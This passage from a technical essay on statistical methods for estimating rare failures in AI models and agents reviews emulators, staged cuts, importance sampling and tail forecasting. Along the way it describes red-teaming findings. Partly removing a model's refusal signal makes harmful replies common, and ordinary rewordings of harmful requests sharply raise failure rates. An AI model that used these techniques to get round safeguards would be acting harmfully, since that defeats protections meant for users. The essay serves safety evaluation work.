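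The coding-agent scenarios fall between control systems and free text. Task length and number of tools are ordinary numerical inputs, and longer tasks may well lead to steadily worse behaviour. But the agent also reads a written task, and thousands of different tasks fit the same settings. An embedding captures more of the differences between them, but nobody has shown that five or ten of its dimensions explain most of the variation in a failure score. The important features may also differ between failures, since one might be caused by a false claim of authority and another by a misleading file name.

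### Whether close variants get similar scores

Even with few active inputs, an emulator also needs the score to vary smoothly, because it can't predict abrupt changes between neighbouring tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) provides some evidence about such changes. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and close variants.

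This drop alone doesn't show that the scores are jagged. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all eight answers from two tries at each of four variants would be right only 78% of the time, and more tries would lower that further. The measured 86% is higher, so errors probably cluster on particular questions or families, and an emulator relies on such clusters. But many families evidently contain both right and wrong answers, so one correct answer is weak evidence about the variants.

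The result may also be worse for images than for text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to think helped much less with those errors. Mistakes on easy questions may follow a different pattern from harmful actions by an agent.

An evaluator can measure smoothness directly before paying for a search. For example, they could write four versions of each of 50 scenarios and run every version three times. These 600 runs would cost about \$1,100 at \$1.84 each. The evaluator can then compare how much scores vary between runs of one version, between versions of one scenario, and between scenarios. If scores differ as much between versions of the same scenario as between unrelated scenarios, a scenario's settings do little to predict its score, and no choice of length-scale can fix that. The evaluator would then need to find better coordinates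 or test at random.

### Screening can discard the input that matters

The most obvious remedy for too many dimensions is to find the active inputs and ignore the rest. An evaluator can vary all the settings in a first batch of runs, fit a regression, and keep the settings with large effects. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a Gaussian process with a separate length-scale for each input. Inputs that hardly matter will have very long length-scales.

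Both methods judge an input mainly by its effect over the whole space, so they may drop one that matters in only a small part of it, even if a failure depends on that input. Suppose a browser raises the coding agent's score by 5 points, but only when task length and conflict are both in the top tenth of their ranges. If the two settings vary independently, this is 1% of scenarios. The browser then raises the average score by only 0.05 points, so almost any screening method would drop it.

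A variance term for dropped inputs, like the one in the Galform study, would not stop the search from cutting these failures if the term is an average over the space. If half of the scenarios include a browser, ignoring that setting adds a variance of only 0.06, or a standard deviation of 0.25 points. In the affected corner, a scenario with a browser scores 2.5 points above the average for its other settings, which is ten of those standard deviations. The search could therefore cut the whole corner with high confidence.

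Evaluators can reconsider dropped inputs in each wave, as Vernon and colleagues did when they went from five active inputs to ten. This helps only if the early waves have not cut the corner of the input space that contains the failures. Evaluators should also keep any setting active if it could plausibly enable a forbidden action, even if its average effect is close to zero.

### Projecting embeddings to a few dimensions

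The cube calculation does not apply directly to embeddings. Many embedding models scale every vector to length 1, so the squared distance between two texts is at most 4 in any number of dimensions. With a length-scale of 1, every pair of texts then has a correlation of at least 0.14. The evaluator should therefore choose the length-scale by looking at the distances between prompts. A length-scale that is long compared with those distances makes unrelated prompts look informative about each other.

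Projection reduces the embedding to perhaps five or ten numbers. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the texts differ most. It requires no test runs, but those directions may describe topic and style rather than anything that predicts failure. If a harmful request and a harmless one differ only in a dropped direction, they project to the same point and the emulator gives them the same prediction.

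An evaluator could instead choose directions that predict the score, but estimating them requires graded runs. If few of those runs are failures, the directions will mostly describe variation among passes. Results from earlier models, which ProEval uses, can provide some information about which directions predict the score, but they may miss what is new about the current model.

### Length-scales that grow with dimension

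Typical distances grow with $\sqrt{d}$, so another remedy is to make the length-scale grow at the same rate. If $\ell = c\sqrt{d}$, the correlation at the typical distance becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{12c^2}\right)$$

which no longer depends on $d$. Hvarfner and colleagues build this into the prior on the length-scales. At the prior's most probable value, $c$ is about 0.2 and the correlation is 0.14 in any number of dimensions.

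They tested the idea in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to search for the single best input. Many researchers had thought the plain version of this method stopped working at around 20 dimensions. With the new prior, the plain version finished first or second on all five of their large tasks, which had between 124 and 6,392 dimensions. But finding one good input is much easier than ruling out all the bad ones, and later work suggests the success does not carry over to cutting.

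Papenmeier and colleagues attribute good results in about 1,000 dimensions to local search rather than to an accurate emulator. The optimiser tries inputs close to the best one so far, so it can improve without much information about the rest of the space. They also found that two popular benchmark problems have a simple structure that suits long length-scales.

More direct evidence comes from *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the flexible Gaussian process with a nearly linear model. This model matched the best optimisers on problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs. But when fitted to 400 evenly spread points and tested on 100 others, the linear models generally predicted worse than the standard Gaussian process. On points that an optimiser had chosen, all the models did about equally well. Success at optimisation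 is therefore poor evidence that an emulator is accurate across the space, as an implausibility cut requires.

The same team also searched for molecules in a 256-dimensional space, where a neural network had encoded each molecule as a list of numbers. Of their tasks, this is the closest to a search over text embeddings. On this task, their linear model clearly beat the method of Hvarfner and colleagues. A nearly linear model may be a good guide to where scores rise, but it cannot represent an isolated pocket of failures.

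The most recent comparison, *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), supports the simple Gaussian process as an optimiser. It found no compelling evidence that more complex models do better on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs. Techniques for keeping the search local made no difference once the method had the new prior, which partly contradicts Papenmeier and colleagues, who recommend one of them. On three artificial problems, however, a different method won each time by a wide margin.

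*BO-Arena* also includes a test with about 20,000 evaluations, in which a Gaussian process fitted to only the latest 100 observations performed about as well as a much more elaborate method. An optimiser can apparently discard most of its earlier observations, but a staged search can't, because it needs evidence about every scenario it removes.

The new prior is also risky to use for cuts because it is very broad. In the earlier example of a single run that scored 1, if every length-scale takes the prior's most probable value, the optimistic score at the typical distance is 8.7 and the search keeps the input. The prior's median is 20 times longer than that value. At the median, the correlation is 0.995, the optimistic score is 1.6, and one passing run removes almost the entire space. The prior therefore allows both kinds of failure, and the right length-scale has to be determined from the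 runs.

A cautious evaluator could apply the cut with several length-scales that fit the runs about equally well, and remove an input only if it fails the cut under all of them. This takes no extra runs, but it will retain more of the space. If the result depends on the length-scale for nearly every input, there are too few runs to justify a cut.

### Sampling a tiny retained region

The next wave needs inputs from the retained region, but even with a good emulator, that region may be too small to find by chance in many dimensions. Drovandi, Nott and Pagendam (2017), in *A Semi-Automatic Method for History Matching using Sequential Monte Carlo*, solve this by carrying a population of points from wave to wave. After each cut, the method discards the points that fail and copies the survivors to restore the population's size. It then moves each copy by random steps, accepting a step only if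 the new point passes the cut for every emulator so far. The steps spread the copies through the region and need only emulator predictions, not simulator runs.

Drovandi and colleagues tried this on a model of rainfall and river flow with seven parameters. Each wave halved the retained region, so after 29 waves it was about one part in 500 million of the original space. Random sampling would have needed about 500 million draws to find each point that passed. The new method accepted between 7% and 18% of its proposed steps. They consider this low for seven parameters, though simpler versions of the random steps did much worse.

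The difficulty comes from the region's shape. In an example with only two inputs, the region broke into separate pieces. One piece had poor scores and stayed in the search only because no run landed near it until the fifth wave. In the rainfall study, a similar search without an emulator produced much simpler shapes, so the emulator's uncertainty had caused most of the complexity. Four separate pieces in a retained region therefore don't necessarily mean that the agent has four kinds of failure.

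Poor sampling can also miss regions that a good cut has kept. When the team used a common shortcut, which fits one bell-shaped distribution to the surviving points and draws new ones from it, some islands received almost no points, so the search would have left them untested without having ruled them out. The HPV study handled this problem by temporarily relaxing the cutoff when it found too few points, then working back towards the stricter one.

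Drovandi and colleagues choose each cutoff so that half of the points survive, whatever their implausibility. In a failure search, this would remove half of the scenarios in every wave, even if all of them might fail. An evaluator should therefore change this rule, keeping the final cutoff at 3 and using looser cutoffs only as steps towards it.

This kind of sampling is useful when the evaluator can create a scenario from any combination of settings. It is unnecessary for a fixed list of 10,000 scenarios, because the emulator can check all of them in a few seconds.

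## What rare failures do to the cut

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the inputs that cause it do so only occasionally. A coding agent might fail every time on one scenario in 10,000 and never on the others, which leaves the emulator with no failures to learn from. Or it might fail on most scenarios, but only once in several thousand runs of each. Each run is then a poor measurement of the scenario it tests, so a scenario can look safe even after many runs.

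Researchers often hold either the prompt or the random sampling of replies fixed to study the other. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) consider models that always choose the most probable next token, so a prompt always gets the same answer. They estimate what share of prompts lead to a particular token when that share is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's replies are harmful.

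### When every run passes

If 1 in 10,000 scenarios fails, the chance that 300 random runs all pass is $0.9999^{300}$, or 97%. Some earlier searches had much easier targets. For GENIE-1, 0.8% of random settings were plausible, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7% of randomly chosen GSM8K questions in the ProEval tests.

A first wave without failures can still guide the search, as Galform's did, if the graded scores of passing runs rise towards the failures. The alternative is to train a model to predict failures directly, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this is itself a difficult rare-event problem, because there are almost no failures to train on.

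### A slope and a spike

Suppose the coding agent's three settings (task length, number of tools and conflict between instructions) each run from 0 to 1, and the score is 2.4 times their sum, so the highest possible score is 7.2. With λ = 7, only scenarios in one corner fail, about 1 in 10,000.

Of 300 random runs, about 39 would score above 5, and the best would typically score about 6.6. Even if single runs vary by a point, a linear trend fitted to all 300 would predict the score in the corner with a standard error of about 0.2. The evaluator can therefore decide where to run the next wave before seeing any failures.

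Now suppose that the score is 9 inside a small cube that spans 4.6% of each setting's range, and 1 everywhere else. The failure rate is again about 1 in 10,000, but 97% of searches would now begin with 300 scores of 1. A flat function has the highest likelihood given those scores, so an emulator fitted by maximum likelihood would predict 1 everywhere with almost no uncertainty. The first cut would then remove the whole test space, including the failures.

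A more cautious evaluator could keep the same starting mean of 3 and standard deviation of 2 but fix the length-scale at 0.05, about the width of the cube. A passing run then rules out only the inputs within about 1.1 length-scales of it, and 300 runs rule out roughly a fifth of the space. The cube would probably survive the cut, but so would most other scenarios, and the emulator would give no reason to test the cube next.

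Many real failures may lie between these extremes, with raised scores only in a limited area around them. That area must cover about 1% of the test space for 300 random runs to have a 95% chance of landing in it at least once. This is 100 times the size of the failure region, or 4.6 times its width in each of three dimensions. If an agent leaks a password only when a file has one particular name, there may be no such area.

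Parulekar and Liu describe a similar difficulty with text. For the rarest tokens, methods that search through prompts often find no prompt that triggers the token, so they estimate its probability as exactly zero. Their own method searches the model's internal activations, where small continuous steps can gradually raise the token's score. They tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers. A tester who sees only the model's replies cannot use this method.

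### Staged thresholds that keep the probability

A staged search can sometimes move toward more severe failures using only the model's replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Their method, RareTrap, normally starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets a threshold that the 100 most severe replies reach. It then makes small random changes to the prompts that produced those 100 replies to fill a new sample, and rejects any change that drops the reply below the threshold. The most severe tenth of the new sample sets the next threshold.

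Each completed stage keeps a tenth of its sample, so after $k$ stages the estimated failure rate is

$$0.1^k \times \text{share of the last sample that fails}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the last sample reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives a failure rate of 0.034%. The search took 3,700 model runs, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one reply that long. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimated rate was 1.3%, and the search took 1,900 runs.

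RareTrap discards low-scoring prompts, much as a cut does, but it scores them on their actual replies and records what share it discarded. It can still miss a spike, because its small steps are unlikely to reach a failure surrounded by low scores. The results suggest that reply length rises gradually toward the failures, at least for these prompts. A score for harmful actions may jump abruptly instead, if the agent always either refuses or fully complies.

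The rates also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues built each prompt by converting a random point in a 200-dimensional space into 40 tokens, so the prompts hardly resemble ordinary requests. A safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts for Claude. Using a different small model to define the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore present the rates as a way to compare models, not as estimates of what users would see.

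In four settings that were also sampled at random, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with the random estimate. According to the RareTrap paper, tied scores can bias the method. This would matter for an agent evaluation, since a rubric with whole-number grades would produce ties constantly.

### Failures that appear once in thousands of replies

Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks. They first took one greedy reply to each request, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. They then drew 10,000 random replies to each request and had an automatic judge grade them.

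| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An evaluator who made one greedy run per request would have recorded five failures for Llama-3.1-8B. With 10,000 samples, there were about 232.

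Some of the difference could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model's replies. At that rate, false alarms could explain 18% of requests but not 74%. Evaluators searching for rare outputs should still read the replies the judge flags.

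Even with a perfect emulator, the cut can remove scenarios that rarely fail, because the failure region is defined by the average score over repeated runs. A scenario that scores 0 on 9,999 runs and 10 on one averages 0.001, so the cut correctly removes it by that definition. But if users meet the scenario a million times, the agent will fail about 100 times.

The evaluator can instead define failure by probability and keep every scenario that has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run. By the $3/p$ rule, showing that one scenario is below this limit takes about 30,000 clean runs, which cost about \$55,000 at \$1.84 each. The emulator can reduce this cost only by combining results from similar scenarios, and this works only if their failure probabilities are also similar.

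Rewording a request in ordinary language may greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the tested model's safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The average over all 26 wordings is therefore at least 1%, but someone who tested only the original wording would almost certainly see no failure.

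This compares the original request with the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would change the probability less. The smallest estimates are also uncertain, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to check a probability of 1 in 8 million. But direct sampling confirmed the general effect. On 100 of the requests, with 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

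An embedding would probably place these wordings close together. An emulator with a length-scale long enough to combine them could use thousands of clean replies to one wording as evidence that another is safe. Using a new wording for each run, like using a new task for each repeat, would avoid this mistake only if there were enough runs to include the bad wordings.

### Importance sampling

Statisticians have ways to estimate rare probabilities without waiting for the failures to occur naturally. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate. Let $u(x)$ be the probability of drawing $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the search. With $n$ draws, the estimated failure rate is

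$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the draw fails and 0 if it passes. For example, suppose an altered model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and each of these replies is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. If 100 of 500 replies are harmful, each has a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues made such altered models by partly removing an internal signal associated with refusal. To keep the replies close to the original model's, they mixed the two models' predictions and could switch back to the original after the first few tokens. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. They tested only single-turn conversations and models that do not write out their reasoning before answering.

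The weights make the estimate correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. If the altered model produces some kinds of harmful reply very rarely, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

This method requires access to the model's weights to alter the model and to calculate each reply's probability under the two versions. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies therefore cannot use it.

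### Weighted ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), keeps the original model and changes how many samples continue from each partly written reply. The method starts many replies with equal weight and pauses them at intervals. It sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies replies in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones. The replies that remain in a group share its total weight.

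Suppose 1,000 partial replies each have a weight of 0.001, and 990 look harmless while 10 look suspicious, so the groups have total weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If the method runs 500 continuations from each group, each harmless continuation has a weight of 0.00198 and each suspicious one 0.00002. The suspicious group grows from 10 replies to 500, but its total weight is still 0.01, so its share of the final estimate does not grow.

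An implausibility cut would keep the 10 suspicious replies and give the other 990 a weight of zero. If one of the 990 was going to end in failure, the estimate would permanently miss it. The weighted ensemble continues some replies from the harmless group, and a failure among them counts 99 times as much as one from the suspicious group. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. Bad grouping increases the variance, so the method needs more samples for the same precision.

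The measured savings are modest. For one story prompt given to a small language model, the chance of a toxic continuation was about 1 in 80,000, and the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. These versions grouped the early text by the model's internal representations and the later text by a toxicity score. A version that used only the score needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, probably because it is hard to tell from a few opening words where a story is going.

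That score-only version did better on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. In the three categories that Liu and colleagues highlight, its average estimate differed from the reference by 32% to 61%, compared with 14% to 26% for the version with internal representations. Each average comes from only five repetitions. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129% in the same comparison, so its savings may depend on how well the altered model suits the request.

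A black-box tester could use the score-only version only if the interface lets them pause a reply and continue it in several ways. For an agent, the tester would also have to copy the files and every tool's state at each pause.

Keeping the weights also helps if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while those of two methods whose samples were concentrated on the original failures were off by about 60%. A staged cut has a similar problem, because if a search has removed every scenario that seemed unable to score 7, an evaluator who later decides that 5 is unacceptable must reconsider all those cuts.

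### A Gaussian process that guides the draws

An evaluator without access to the model's internals can still use importance sampling to choose scenarios. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) use a Gaussian-process emulator to sample likely failures more often. Their method multiplies each input's ordinary probability by roughly the emulator's estimate of its chance of failing, and draws most of the next batch from the resulting distribution. It draws the rest from the ordinary distribution.

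These ordinary draws limit the damage when the emulator is wrong. If they make up 10% of the runs, every input has at least a tenth of its usual chance of selection, so no importance weight can exceed 10. The draws serve a similar purpose to an audit of the discarded region, but they are part of every batch. Their share of the runs falls as the search proceeds, but slowly enough that they would eventually reach every part of the space.

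Renganathan and Booth tried the method on two artificial functions and two engineering problems:

| Problem | Inputs | Failure rate | Runs before the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function, lower threshold | 2 | 0.2% | About 100 |
| Herbie function, higher threshold | 2 | 0.009% | About 200 |
| Four-branch function, two thresholds | 2 | 2.3% and 0.07% | A few hundred |
| Beam under load | 4 | 0.035% | About 75 |
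| Shaft under bending and twisting | 5 | 0.00047% | Fewer than 100 |

Random testing would need about 21 million runs to estimate the shaft's failure rate with a standard error of 10%. On the Herbie function with the lower threshold, the five starting runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the search found all four within 45 runs.

In all these problems, the output changes gradually with the inputs. The shaft fails only about once in 210,000 cases because extreme loads are rare, but the stress rises smoothly with the load, so ordinary cases show where the failures are. The inputs are also few and continuous, and repeating a run gives the same result. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that their method scales poorly to many dimensions and does not naturally handle discrete inputs. The method would need changes to handle an agent whose failures are rare outputs.

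The final estimate starts with the emulator's predicted failure rate over a very large sample, which requires no real runs. The weighted results of real runs then correct that prediction. If the emulator predicts 0.8%, and the correction adds 0.3 percentage points for missed failures and subtracts 0.1 for false alarms, the final estimate is 1.0%.

In Renganathan and Booth's formula, the correction uses the same runs used to fit the emulator. A noise-free Gaussian process passes exactly through those runs, so it would show almost no errors there. The accuracy in the table probably comes more from how well the emulator fits smooth functions than from the correction. An evaluator should compare each new batch with the predictions of the emulator fitted before that batch arrived.

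Even correct weights don't help much with a spike. In a search of 300 runs with 10% ordinary draws, only 30 runs are chosen without the emulator. If the emulator predicts no failures near a spike that contains 1 in 10,000 scenarios, those 30 runs have a 0.3% chance of hitting it. If one hits, its weight of 10 produces an estimated failure rate of 3.3%, over 300 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many searches, but an evaluator runs only one and will almost always miss the spike.

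### Forecasting the worst input from the ones already tested

Another approach is to extrapolate from the most dangerous inputs seen so far. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $p$ that each tested query produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, $n$. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that $-\log(-\log p)$ should rise linearly with $\log n$ for the largest values of $p$. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger $n$.

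For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries fails with probability 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 with probability 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 would fail about 0.2% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. We can therefore predict that a larger set will contain a query with a serious chance of failure before anyone has observed a failure.

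Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true probability. Across all the combinations of sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time.

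Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. That takes a single pass through the model, but it requires access to token probabilities and misses other harmful replies. The researchers also tried repeated sampling, which needs only the model's replies. They drew at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but the same number of agent runs would cost \$1.84 million. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could reduce the number of samples, but only for models whose weights are available.

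A forecast does not identify which query will fail, so it cannot replace a map of the failure region. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Attackers who adapt their requests would break that assumption, and so would using an emulator to select test queries with high predicted scores.

An evaluator could still use the idea when auditing discarded scenarios. Even if all 300 audit runs pass, the ten highest scores may show whether scores near λ are likely among the thousands of scenarios left untested. If those ten rise steadily towards λ, the evaluator has reason to restore some of the discarded scenarios. If all ten are low, the evaluator can worry less about slopes but learns almost nothing about spikes.
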